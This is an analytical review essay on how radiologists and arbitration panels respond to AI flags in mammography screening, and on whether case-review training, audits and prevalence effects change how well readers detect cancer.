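These figures suggest that the panel recalled too few of the women whom the AI flagged. If it had used the same threshold whoever raised the flag, such as recalling every woman whose chance of cancer seemed to exceed 2%, cancer would probably be about equally common among the recalled women in each group. Cancer was much more common among the recalled women whom the AI had flagged, which looks like the result of a higher threshold for the AI's flags. The panel should therefore find more cancers if it lowered that threshold.

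But that share is an average over everyone recalled, while a threshold matters only for the women just above or below it. Suppose that 86 of the AI's 1,886 flags each carried a 22% chance of cancer and the other 1,800 each carried a 0.5% chance. Suppose also that the radiologists' flags were mostly borderline, with a 3.4% chance for those the panel accepted and less than 2% for the rest. A panel that recalled women whose chance of cancer was above 2%, regardless of whether the AI or a radiologist had flagged them, would then have produced the same recall figures.

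To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how many of the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged and the panel did not recall had cancer. If about 62 of them (3.4%) had a cancer that further tests would have found, recalling them all would have found cancer at the same rate as recalling women whom only one radiologist flagged. If only a few did, the panel was right not to recall them. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers were still waiting for data on interval cancers when they published. Without that data, the figures give reason to suspect that the panel recalled too few women, but do not prove it.

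### Whether the panel distrusted AI

Murphy writes in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* that radiologists are up to three times more likely to trust a human opinion than an AI one. Lunit's press release *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* (2025) refers to a "trust gap". Lunit sells the system and, according to MedTech Dive, helped fund the original trial.

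The recall rates measure how often the panel accepted a flag, and trust is only one possible reason for accepting it. When only the AI has flagged an examination, two radiologists have already cleared it, whereas a flag from only one radiologist means the two disagreed. A panel that ignored the AI and counted the radiologists' votes would therefore also recall fewer patients flagged only by the AI than patients flagged by one radiologist. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers acknowledge the signs on the AI-flagged mammograms may also have been less obvious to a radiologist. To isolate trust, an experiment would have to show reviewers identical marks and vary the source they are told the marks came from.

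The type of cancer accounts for part of the gap. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* also reports results for invasive cancers alone, which exclude those still confined to where they began. Of the women recalled on the AI's flags, 13% had invasive cancer, compared with about 3% of those recalled on one radiologist's flags, so the ratio fell from more than six to about four.

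A German study allows a rough check on whether a panel more willing to accept AI flags would have found many more cancers. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added a different program, Transpara, to the double reading of 15,356 women. Subtracting the double-reading results from the results for all three readers leaves 861 examinations that only the AI flagged. The panel recalled 149 of these women (17%) and found 10 cancers, or 1.2 per 100 flags. It accepted such flags nearly four times as often as the Stockholm panel but found hardly more cancers per flag.

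This suggests that the Stockholm panel was not discarding large numbers of cancers that tests would have found, but the evidence is weak because the German program raised a lone flag on 5.6% of all women, compared with 3.4% in Stockholm. A program that flags more women will usually have a smaller share of cancers among its flags, which could hide the benefit of a panel more willing to act on flags.

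### Arbitration with long follow-up

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had the follow-up data that the Stockholm analysis lacked. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016, and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The count included cancers that doctors found at the original screen, interval cancers, and cancers found at the next screen three years later. The researchers excluded women whose images the AI system could not process and a few with unclear records, leaving 45,602 women, of whom 723 had cancer.

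The researchers used these records to compare two forms of double reading. In the human arm, they combined the original opinions of the first and second readers. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the output of a Google AI system. They then applied each centre's arbitration rule. One centre arbitrates only when the two opinions differ, while the other arbitrates whenever either opinion favours recall.

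Across the two arms, 8,732 cases went to arbitration, and 22 NHS readers working in pairs made new decisions on them. Each pair first examined the mammogram and any earlier one. They then saw the human readers' written opinions and diagrams and, in the AI arm, the boxes the system had drawn around suspicious areas, but not its scores. Unlike the multi-vendor simulation, this study could therefore show how arbitrators react to an AI opinion. However, the women's care did not depend on the new decisions, and only one of the 22 readers had used AI before.

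| | Human arm, before and after arbitration | AI arm, before and after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers (136) | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

The figures before arbitration count a case as recalled if either opinion favoured recall. By that count, the AI arm identified about a third of the cancers that would otherwise surface later, more than twice the human arm's share. Arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage. Final overall sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the AI had not led to earlier detection. The AI saved work by cutting human screen readings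 by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%.

Arbitrators rejected correct human flags too. The published percentages imply that, among cancers that surfaced later and had either reached arbitration or counted as recalls, arbitrators overruled the flags on 59% in the human arm and 75% in the AI arm. Most of the loss would therefore have happened with any source of flags on cancers this difficult, and the AI itself could explain only the smaller remaining difference.

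### Where the AI had put its marks

Arbitrators overruled the AI system's recall of 93 women who did have cancer. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. Some of the 93 recalls may not have pointed to the cancer, because a recall counted as correct if the woman had cancer anywhere, even if the system had drawn its box around something else.

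Warren and colleagues could check the location for 84 of the 93 cases, because experts who took no part in the arbitration had outlined each cancer. In 24 cases, the system had marked the cancer and nothing else. In 20, it had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere. In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another. In the remaining 36 cases (43%), it had not marked the cancer.

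In those 36 cases the tool missed the cancer and raised a false alarm elsewhere. Arbitrators who saw nothing wrong in the marked area were right about that area. Further tests after a recall might still have found the cancer by luck if they had covered more than the marked area, but the AI's output gave the arbitrators no reason to look where the cancer was.

Even a correctly placed box was not always useful, because for cancers that surfaced later, the experts outlined the area where the cancer eventually appeared, and the earlier mammogram may have shown little there. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers knowing that the women had cancer, and still classed 41% of the screening images as truly negative. The AI system in that review marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases and a wrong place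 in 11. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, another tool gave an intermediate or high score to 10 interval cancers but marked the cancer itself in only 3.

Readers therefore discarded good advice in at most 48 of the 93 cases. The clearest examples are the 24 cases with a single, correctly placed mark.

Among women without cancer, the AI system flagged 3,124 cases that went to arbitration, and arbitrators overruled 2,307 of those flags (74%). They also overruled 80 of about 105 flags on cancers that surfaced later (76%), but only 13 of about 332 flags on cancers found at the original screen (4%). So arbitrators were very good at telling the AI's flags on visible cancers from its false alarms, but no better than chance at telling its flags on later cancers from false alarms. The misplaced boxes help explain this, since a box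 on healthy tissue looks like a false alarm whether or not the woman has cancer somewhere else.

Telling arbitrators to trust the AI more would only have lowered their threshold for recall. If they had accepted all 2,400 of the flags they overruled, 3.9% of the additional women recalled would have had cancer, but only about 2% would have had a cancer that the system had marked in the right place. Among women the Stockholm panel recalled after a flag from one radiologist, 3.4% had cancer. By that standard, the London arbitrators were slightly too strict if every woman with cancer counts, but not if the system also has to have marked the cancer correctly.

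The same ambiguity could affect the Stockholm follow-up. At the London rates, about 70 of the 1,800 women whom the panel did not recall would have cancer, but only about 40 would have it at the marked place. The number needed to match one radiologist's flags is 62, between these two figures. These estimates are rough because the two services use different software and screening intervals, but they suggest that counting later cancers won't show whether the AI's flags match a radiologist's unless someone also checks where the AI put its marks.

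### Faint findings

A reader who has already judged an area normal will probably find a mark there more convincing if the problem is easy to see on a second look. Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*. Twelve Japanese doctors, from junior residents to radiologists, read 200 chest radiographs, 60 of them abnormal, and then re-read each one with software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had established where the abnormalities were, so they could calculate the share of correct flags that readers accepted, which was not possible in the Stockholm analysis.

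In 117 instances, the software marked an abnormality that a doctor had missed, and the doctor accepted the mark in 78 of them (67%). Doctors accepted 74% of the marks on abnormalities that two radiologists had rated as distinct, but only 55% of those on obscure ones. Experience made almost no difference, with 67% acceptance among doctors with less than six years' experience and 66% among the others. The software also marked only 50% of the obscure abnormalities, compared with 93% of the distinct ones.

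The visibility of an abnormality only partly explains why doctors rejected correct marks. They accepted 81% of the marks on "relatively obvious" abnormalities but 68% of those on the most obvious ones, where they rejected 13 of 41 correct marks. These totals come from adding up the researchers' figures for each grade. The counts are small, and several doctors often missed the same abnormality, so the 41 marks are less informative than 41 separate cases would be. The correct answers also came from agreement among radiologists, not from biopsies, so a doctor who rejected a mark on an obscure shadow may sometimes have had a reasonable case. Konica Minolta, one of the software's makers, supported the study.

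In breast screening, cancers that only an AI system flags are likely to be difficult to detect, since both human readers have missed them. In the German study, four of the nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were purely lobular. The average reader in that study detected half of the purely lobular cancers, while the AI detected 13 of 14. The average reader also detected 67% of cancers that appeared as a distortion of the breast's normal structure without calcium deposits, compared with 92% for the AI. To confirm such flags, a panel has to recognise patterns that its own members often miss.

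### Extra marks and earlier images

Several marks on one mammogram may make the correct one less persuasive. In Warren and colleagues' study, the AI system drew an average of 1.27 false boxes on the images of women with cancer whose flags arbitrators overruled, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. The researchers suggest that the extra boxes may have contributed to the rejections. Arbitrators saw no scores, so they could not tell which box the system rated most suspicious.

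However, some of that difference follows from the misplaced marks. Each of the 36 women whose cancer the system had not marked must have had at least one false box, or the system would not have flagged her. To show that extra boxes distract readers, one would have to compare how often arbitrators overruled cases with a correct box and extra boxes against cases with only a correct box. Arbitrators overruled 24 of the former and 20 of the latter, but the published counts don't include how many of each they accepted.

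Earlier mammograms give readers another reason to reject a flag. If a suspicious spot looked the same three years ago, a reader will usually take it to be harmless. The London AI system did not analyse earlier images, and 12 of the 21 readers who answered a later survey said it was unreliable in cases that had them. Earlier images were available for 75% of the women with cancer whose flags arbitrators overruled, but for only about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Where earlier images were available, readers reported that the images had changed the decision in 66% of the overruled cancers, compared with 60% of arbitrated cases overall. That second difference is small, so the difference in availability is stronger evidence than the readers' reports.

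Comparing a flagged mammogram with earlier images works well when the flag is a false alarm. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), two Norwegian radiologists reviewed 120 mammograms to which two AI systems, one of them Lunit's, had given high scores although no cancer appeared within six years. With earlier images, the radiologists rated 93% of the mammograms as plainly negative. In a separate set without earlier images, they rated 58% as plainly negative and most of the others as probably benign. The radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, which would have made them readier to dismiss the marks in both sets but can't easily explain the gap.

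The same reasoning can mislead reviewers when a cancer grows slowly. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in the German study were of a type whose cells divide slowly. If such cancers change little between screens, an unchanged image is weaker evidence of safety for the cancers where an AI flag would help most. The German researchers did not test this, which would require measuring how much those cancers had changed since the previous screen.

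### When most flags are false

Reviewers also learn how often flags are correct. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study of older detection software in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. A competent reader should reject roughly that many when the software raises so many false alarms, but a reader who has dismissed dozens of marks in a row may only glance at the next one, even though it is correct. The London arbitrators had a less extreme version of the same task, since 8,148 of their 8,732 cases did not involve cancer.

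*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how much readers' expectations can matter. It compared readings of the same 758 examinations in two settings. Half of the women had cancer. When radiologists first read these mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, they flagged 34%. Radiologists who read them without AI in a reader study enriched with cancer cases flagged 59%. Sensitivity was 64% in ordinary screening and 84% in the study, while specificity was 96% and 67%.

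The radiologists in the two settings were different, and those in the study knew that no woman's care depended on their readings, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole change. Still, radiologists will evidently call many of the signs let pass in screening when they expect more cancer. The 67% acceptance in the chest radiograph study probably overstates acceptance in ordinary work for the same reason, because nearly a third of its images were abnormal.

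A low expected yield is a legitimate reason to demand stronger evidence before recalling someone, but readers make a mistake when they apply the same expectation to flags that differ in quality. In Stockholm, AI flags that no radiologist supported yielded 1.0 cancer per 100, while those that one radiologist supported yielded 9.7. A panel that thinks of AI flags in general as mostly false would be too sceptical of the supported ones.

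### Noticing a problem and changing a decision

A mark can help a reader who has not looked at the right place just by drawing attention to it. But Gilbert and colleagues note that readers also see some abnormalities and dismiss them. In those cases the mark has to change the reader's judgment, and a box on an image doesn't explain why the reader should reconsider.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment outside medicine that measured agreement with an AI system separately from changes of decision. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They then saw the AI's score and reasoning for each aspect, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. Without telling the raters, the researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They analysed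 26 of these errors.

Raters recorded clear disagreement with 44% of the planted errors, and they also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. They seldom revised their own scores, doing so 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. Whether the AI was right affected how strongly raters disagreed with it much more than how often they changed their minds.

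A low revision rate means different things depending on whether the AI's score is correct. A rater who spots a wrong AI score and keeps a sound score of their own has done the right thing. The revision rate for correct AI scores is more relevant to dismissed correct flags, because raters tended to agree with those scores (3.85 out of 5 on average) but revised their own only 17% of the time. Some of their scores were presumably close to the AI's already and needed no revision, so this doesn't show how often raters ignored advice they accepted. The correct answers also came from a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments, although raters detected errors at much the same rate when Dong and colleagues used the raters' own first scores as the standard.

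In the London study, pairs of arbitrators recorded whether they were satisfied with the AI's assessment. They were dissatisfied in 87% of the cases in which they overruled its recommendation to recall a woman who had cancer, compared with 48% of all cases in the AI arm. In most of these overruled cases, they had apparently considered the AI's opinion and disagreed with it rather than overlooked it. It is unclear from the record whether the dissatisfaction or the decision came first, since a pair that had already decided against recall would naturally express dissatisfaction with a system that recommended it. In the other 13% of the overruled cases, about 12 women, the pair expressed no dissatisfaction with the AI and still decided against recall.

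By the end of that study, most of the readers trusted the system "somewhat", the second-lowest of five grades. Warren and colleagues propose that future versions show the type of abnormality found and the confidence level for each box, and also use earlier images. An arbitrator who thinks a spot is harmless because it hasn't changed in three years could then check that judgment against the system's comparison with the earlier image. Warren and colleagues also suggest giving readers feedback on the AI's predictions and the women's outcomes, though it's unclear whether that would make readers accept more correct flags.

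## Training detection by reviewing cases with known answers

When a tool misses a cancer, readers have to find it on their own, and they need much the same skill to confirm a correct flag on a faint one. Case-review training aims to improve this skill. Readers judge cases with known answers, usually without a tool's marks, and then see where they went wrong. Researchers have studied this training mainly in mammography and have measured its results more often with another test than in ordinary screening.

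### One session, step by step

Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, tested a self-paced course on DVD. They first gave American radiologists a test of 109 mammograms and noted which findings they often missed or misread. They then chose 40 teaching cases to match those findings: 18 cancers, 6 harmless cases that a panel of three experts would still have recalled, and 16 harmless cases that the experts would have cleared. A course that contained only cancers could teach readers what cancer looks like, but not which suspicious-looking findings don't need a recall.

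For each case, the radiologist decided whether to recall the woman and, if so, clicked on the most important finding. Readers have to decide before seeing the answer because a cancer often looks obvious once it has been pointed out, and they could easily believe they would have found it. The click also distinguishes a reader who saw the cancer from one who recalled the woman because of a harmless spot elsewhere.

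The program then showed whether the answer was right and displayed the mammogram again with any important finding marked. A short note explained why an expert would or would not recall the woman.

Once readers see the location, they can work out what kind of mistake they made. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* distinguishes misperception, where the radiologist doesn't notice the lesion, from misinterpretation, where the radiologist notices it but doesn't think it suspicious enough for a recall. The two errors have different remedies. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review, suggests a structured search pattern and a systematic second look for readers who stop looking after their first finding. A reader who saw the cancer and dismissed it probably needs to compare more cancers of that type with harmless findings that resemble them.

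A final test on new cases shows whether readers have learned anything that applies beyond the training cases, since they might remember the answers to familiar ones. The new set should be about as difficult as the old one and include harmless cases, or a reader could get a perfect score by calling every patient back. Geller and colleagues gave nearly all their trained radiologists the final test of 110 mammograms between three and nine months after the course, which is long enough for a short-lived effect to fade.

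### Immediate, delayed and summary feedback

Readers on the DVD course learned the answer after every case. Other courses that offer "immediate" feedback give it only at the end of a set, which may be hours after the reader judged the first case. In principle, feedback on a case works best while the reader still remembers what they saw and why they made their decision. But case-by-case feedback could also mislead readers, because after a few vivid misses they may recall more women without learning how many needless recalls would result.

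Summary feedback gives a reader's overall rates, often beside those of colleagues or experts. A reader who recalls 35% of the cancer-free cases while colleagues recall 25% can see that their threshold may be too low, but not which shadows they are misjudging. Delayed feedback comes after many cases, or months or years later, once a missed cancer has appeared. By then the reader has probably forgotten the case, but the feedback can be about a real decision they made at work.

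None of the studies below compares these kinds of feedback directly. The trial by Geller and colleagues comes closest. Everyone in it, including the control group, received a summary report after the first test, so it measures what reviewing individual cases adds to a summary.

### Test sets and the threshold for recall

A course aimed at one type of cancer can help readers find more of that type. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) worked with 25 doctors in Vietnam, where radiologists had been missing many spiculated masses, which have thin lines radiating from them. The doctors had read mammograms for an average of two years. At a workshop in Hanoi, they judged 60 cases, including 22 cancers, 19 of which were spiculated masses. After they finished, software called BREAST displayed each doctor's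 marks alongside the true location and type of every cancer. The next day, the doctors read a second set of 60 cases, including 20 cancers, 10 of which were spiculated masses.

The doctors found about 60% of the spiculated masses in the second set, compared with about 50% in the first. The published gain of 20.6% is relative to the starting value. Doctors with less than two years' experience improved from 38% to 53%, while the others went from 65% to 69%, which could be due to chance. The second set's cancers were not easier to find, since Australian radiologists had missed 33% of its spiculated masses on average, compared with 27% in the first set.

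But the doctors' specificity fell by 18.5% of its starting value, meaning they recalled more women without cancer. Their AUC fell by 5.4%, meaning they were slightly worse at separating women with cancer from the others. A related score that gives credit only for marking the cancer in the right place rose by 11%. The doctors may have learned where to look in women they might have recalled anyway, but also started to see star shapes in healthy tissue, which would explain both results. Trieu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not select normal cases with the aim of reducing false alarms.

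The doctors may also have lowered their threshold because they learned from the feedback how common cancer was. They knew beforehand that the sets contained extra cancers, but not how many. After the first set, they learned that more than a third of the women had cancer, which was a good reason to be more suspicious the next day. A control group that read both sets without feedback would have helped separate these effects from differences between the sets, such as harder normal cases in the second.

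In other studies, sensitivity also rose after training while specificity fell. *From training to audit* (Geertse, 2026) reviews 18 studies of additional training for mammogram readers, 11 of which used test sets. In one of these studies, Urban and colleagues (2007) trained 35 American radiologists who read fewer than 300 mammograms a year. In five sessions over 11 months, the radiologists judged difficult cases and received feedback at the end of each session. The researchers swapped two sets of 45 cases between groups, so unequal difficulty cannot explain the results. Sensitivity rose from 76% to 84%, and specificity fell from 81% to 76%. These rates give a small rise in d′, from 1.58 to 1.70, and a fall in c from 0.09 to −0.14, so most of the change was in the threshold.

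Training may also make readers agree more with the experts without making them much better at recognising cancer. Berg and colleagues (2002), also in Geertse's review, gave 23 radiologists a day of lectures and discussion on the BI-RADS scale. Afterwards, the radiologists recommended a biopsy for 88% of cancers, up from 73%, but also for 51% of harmless lesions, up from 43%. Their AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.82 when measured against the experts' opinions, but only from 0.70 to 0.71 against tissue results.

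The results from Australia are more encouraging. Radiologists there have used BREAST since 2011 to assess themselves on sets of 60 cases, with feedback after each set. Suleiman and colleagues (2016) followed 14 of these radiologists from 2011 to 2013 and found that their sensitivity rose from 74% to 89% and their specificity from 67% to 74%, so d′ rose from 1.08 to 1.87. Poot and colleagues (2016) also found gains in both measures among 39 American radiology residents, who received individual feedback after every 100 cases. Over three rotations, the residents' sensitivity rose from 77% to 82% and their specificity from 79% to 86%.

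A lower threshold cannot raise both measures, so these readers probably became better at telling cancers from other cases. The reason is less clear, because neither study had an untrained control group. The residents were learning radiology throughout the 27 months of the study, and the Australians had done two more years of clinical work by the last test. Radiologists who return to a voluntary programme every year may also be unusually keen to improve. *Improvement of Cancer Detection on Mammograms via BREAST Test Sets* (Trieu, Tapia and colleagues, 2019) evaluated the programme again. The 2021 paper cites both evaluations as evidence that regular use improves results on test sets, but neither is evidence that it improves screening.

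### A randomised comparison

PERFORMS, a self-assessment scheme for radiologists in British breast screening, also uses test sets and feedback. Geller and colleagues describe their own process as very similar, so their trial is indirect evidence about such schemes. They randomly assigned 119 radiologists to use the DVD, attend an eight-hour live seminar on the same 40 cases, or join a control group. In the seminar, everyone judged a case on their own screen, then the instructor projected the group's answers and discussed them. If many people had recalled a patient for a harmless finding, for example, the instructor explained what an expert would have done.

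The table shows results for 101 radiologists, who had to mark a cancer in the right place to get credit for it. The d′ values, which come from applying the formula to the group averages, are therefore rough.

| Group | Sensitivity for cancer, before and after | Specificity, before and after | d′, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD (36) | 66.1% → 69.8% | 65.8% → 67.8% | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Live seminar (25) | 62.0% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 69.2% | 0.81 → 0.92 |
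| Control (40) | 65.5% → 65.8% | 64.1% → 67.5% | 0.76 → 0.86 |

The control group improved nearly as much as the others. Its members had received the summary report and practised with the software, and some had taken a harder version of the first test. Without a control group, the gains in the DVD and seminar groups would have looked like effects of the training.

After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding a cancer rose 1.28 times as much with the DVD as in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.92), so the result is compatible with no benefit. The seminar group's adjusted specificity was significantly lower than the control group's, and its sensitivity was not significantly higher. The seminar comparison is less reliable because the researchers reassigned radiologists who had a good reason for not attending, which may have left fewer busy ones in the seminar group.

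The DVD group did become more likely to recall the cases that the experts would have recalled (odds ratio 1.34), although this result was of borderline statistical significance. The final test contained 29 such cases but only 15 cancers, so at least 14 of the 29 were harmless. An expert may be right to want further images of a harmless but suspicious finding, but a radiologist who learns to recall such cases has learned the experts' standard for recall and may not detect more cancer.

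Geller and colleagues report a more striking result for positive predictive value, with the odds that a recall was correct increasing 1.81 times as much with the DVD as in the control group. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. At a fixed prevalence, positive predictive value depends only on sensitivity and specificity, and applying the adjusted changes in those two measures to the control group's final results would raise the odds by about 2%, not 81%. The unadjusted averages for positive predictive value also rose almost equally, by 2.2 percentage points in the DVD group and 2.1 in the control group. The gap may come from the statistical model for positive predictive value, which could use only the cases that each radiologist had recalled.

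The trial is therefore weak evidence that the DVD slightly improves detection. The researchers had fewer than the 160 participants they had planned for, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### AI-generated feedback

Software can now write explanations of a trainee's mistakes, which would make feedback on individual cases much cheaper. *RadGame* (Baharoon, Raissi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 18 medical students and chest X-rays. Eight students, chosen at random, drew boxes around the abnormalities in 375 cases. After each case, the program showed radiologists' boxes, and the AI model MedGemma wrote two sentences on how to recognise anything the student had missed. The other ten looked through the same cases with the radiologists' boxes already drawn.

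The researchers measured how accurately the students located abnormalities, not how satisfied they were. Accuracy rose by 68% relative to its starting value in the group with AI feedback and by 17% in the other group. Both groups took the same 25-case test before and after training, so repeating the test can't explain the difference between them, but the final test included no new cases.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the explanations. The students who received AI feedback had to commit to an answer in every case and practised drawing boxes, which was part of the test, while the others only looked. The study would have needed another group that drew boxes and then saw the correct boxes without explanations. Baharoon and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the trained students also marked more healthy areas.

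Two radiologists checked 100 of MedGemma's explanations and found that only 88% described the correct location. The radiologists' boxes would still have shown students the right place, but a beginner might not know whether to believe the text or the box when they disagreed.

### Reviewing missed cancers from ordinary work

When a woman is diagnosed with cancer between screenings (an interval cancer), readers can re-examine the earlier decision by checking whether the cancer was already visible on her last screening mammogram. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms* reports that up to half of interval and screen-detected cancers show some sign on earlier images, but these signs range from harmless-looking spots to obvious cancers. Reviewers' judgments also depend on whether they have seen the later images, which partly explains why estimates of the share of cancers missed range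 from 10% to 35% (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*).

Geertse describes how the Dutch screening programme tries to limit this hindsight. Every three years, experienced radiologists visit each reading unit, the team that reads mammograms for an area. They examine the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers without knowing which breast was affected or where. They then classify each cancer as missed, showing only a minimal sign, or invisible at the time. The unit's own radiologists attend and can dispute the classification. The audit gives feedback on the team's decisions and doesn't assess individuals.

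The sensitivity of Dutch screening rose from 64.5% to 71.6% over four series of audits between 1996 and 2013. The recall rate rose from 0.66% to 1.58%, and the number of cancers found at screening rose from 3.3 to 5.4 per 1,000 women. On these figures, about 23% of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, a very high proportion by the standards of most screening programmes. The Dutch threshold for recall had evidently been so strict that lowering it was worthwhile.

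The readers do not seem to have become better at telling cancers from other findings. A rough calculation from the same figures gives a d′ of 3.1 in the first series and 2.9 in the last, while c falls from 1.2 to 0.9. The share of interval cancers that the auditors classed as missed stayed between 20% and 30%, with no clear trend. Van der Horst and colleagues (2003) had found more encouraging results when they compared two early audit series, in which the share that showed a significant lesion on the earlier mammogram fell from 31% to 18%.

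It is also unclear how much of the rise in sensitivity the audits caused. All the units took part, so there was no comparison group, and the programme switched from film to digital mammography before the last series.

Reviewing the cases of recalled women can instead lead readers to recall fewer. In a study by Mullen and colleagues (2017), also in Geertse's review, ten American radiologists met every week to discuss all the women they had recalled and what further tests had shown. With ordinary digital mammograms, their recall rate fell from 11.1% to 9.2%, and cancer detection fell from 3.8 to 3.1 per 1,000, though the drop in detection could be due to chance. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, the recall rate fell from 7.6% to 6.6%, and the share of recalled women with cancer rose from 6.0% to 10.8%.

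Readers may therefore adjust their threshold to the mistakes they see, recalling more women after seeing missed cancers and fewer after seeing needless recalls. If so, a review that includes only one type of mistake will tend to move the threshold, whether or not it needs to move.

Two other American studies in Geertse's review measured performance in ordinary practice. Linver and colleagues (1992) found that sensitivity rose from 80% to 87% after the 12 radiologists in one practice attended courses of three or four days, while the positive predictive value hardly changed. Adcock (2004) reported a rise in sensitivity from about 72% to 80% after a health organisation introduced regular self-assessment on test cases. That organisation had also restricted mammogram reading to specialists who read large numbers. Neither study had a control group.

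Carney and colleagues (2012) tested a one-hour online course in a randomised trial of radiologists and found no clear effect on their recall rates in practice. The course covered statistics and information on risk but included no cases to judge, so the result provides little evidence about case review.

### Why rare problems escape notice

Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening than in these test sets, and observers miss a larger share of problems when they are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005 and 2007 helped establish it in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. Evans and colleagues explain that people miss a larger share of rare targets even with unlimited time to look, so brief lapses of attention are not the whole cause. When targets are rare, people become less willing to call an ambiguous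 object a target, and they stop searching sooner.

Evans and colleagues looked for the same effect among radiologists at a hospital in Boston. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialists, with each case going to one radiologist. They added the cases so slowly that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, where the prevalence was 50%.

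The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session. They wrongly called 20% of the cancer-free cases abnormal in ordinary work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. All six readers in the session found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. Specialists from the same department could therefore see the missed cancers.

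These rates give a c of 0.16 in ordinary work and −0.28 in the session, so the threshold was lower when cancer was common. They also give a d′ of 1.37 and 1.79, but with only 100 readings in ordinary work, this difference could easily be due to chance. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the comparison of 758 examinations described earlier, shows a larger shift in threshold, with c falling from 0.70 to −0.28, but d′ was lower in the enriched set, at 1.4 instead of 2.1. In both studies, readers lowered their threshold when they expected more cancer, but d′ moved in opposite directions. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not affect the AUC.

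Evans and colleagues couldn't vary prevalence alone, since their session was also obviously an experiment and no patient's care depended on it. They argue that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the extra misses there.

Signal detection theory also gives a formula for how far the threshold should rise when problems are rarer. Suppose that a miss does harm M, a needless call does harm F, and the prevalence is p. A reader who wants to minimise harm should call a case when its appearance is at least this many times likelier with a problem than without one:

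β = [(1 − p) / p] × (F / M)

At a prevalence of 50%, the first factor is 1. At 1%, it is 99, so the evidence must be 99 times as strong to justify a recall. Under the assumptions behind d′, the best value of c is ln(β)/d′. For a reader with a d′ of 1.5, c should rise by about 3.1 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. Evans and colleagues' radiologists changed their c by only 0.44. Readers appear to react to rarity much less than this ideal reader would, although they may weigh the two harms differently in an experiment. The formula cannot be used to judge whether their threshold in the clinic is too strict without a figure for how many needless recalls are worth one cancer found.

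### Short bursts of problem-rich cases

One possible remedy is to give readers, just before they return to ordinary work, a short run of cases in which problems are common, and tell them the answers. Evans and colleagues note that a burst of high-prevalence images can alter the prevalence effect in the laboratory, and they call for research on practical changes that would help in clinics. The answers matter because ordinary work provides few of them, often after a long delay.

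A burst could help by reminding readers that cancer exists, which would lower their threshold and lead them to recall more women with and without cancer. It could also stop readers from ending their search too soon. They might then notice cancers they would otherwise never have looked at, which would improve discrimination. The evidence on prevalence more clearly supports the threshold effect.

If a burst made radiologists read ordinary cases as they had read the cases in the session, Evans and colleagues' rates imply that they would find about 11 more of the 60 cancers in the invented 10,000 cases. They would also needlessly recall about 700 more women, or about 64 for each extra cancer. The true number of extra recalls would probably be lower, because the inserted cancer-free cases must have looked unusually suspicious. The radiologists wrongly called 20% of them abnormal in ordinary work,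 several times the usual recall rate in England.

How long a burst's effect lasts is just as important. After 20 minutes of frequent cancers, a reader may go through several hundred normal mammograms, and each one is a reason to return to the old threshold. Case-review courses also have a high proportion of cancers, so their results hint at how long the effect lasts. In Vietnam, where more than a third of the training cases were cancers, readers recalled many more women the next day. In Geller and colleagues' trial, 45% of the teaching cases were cancers, but the trained groups' thresholds had changed very little when they took the final test months later. An effect that wears off would produce this pattern, though the two courses and their readers differed in many other ways.

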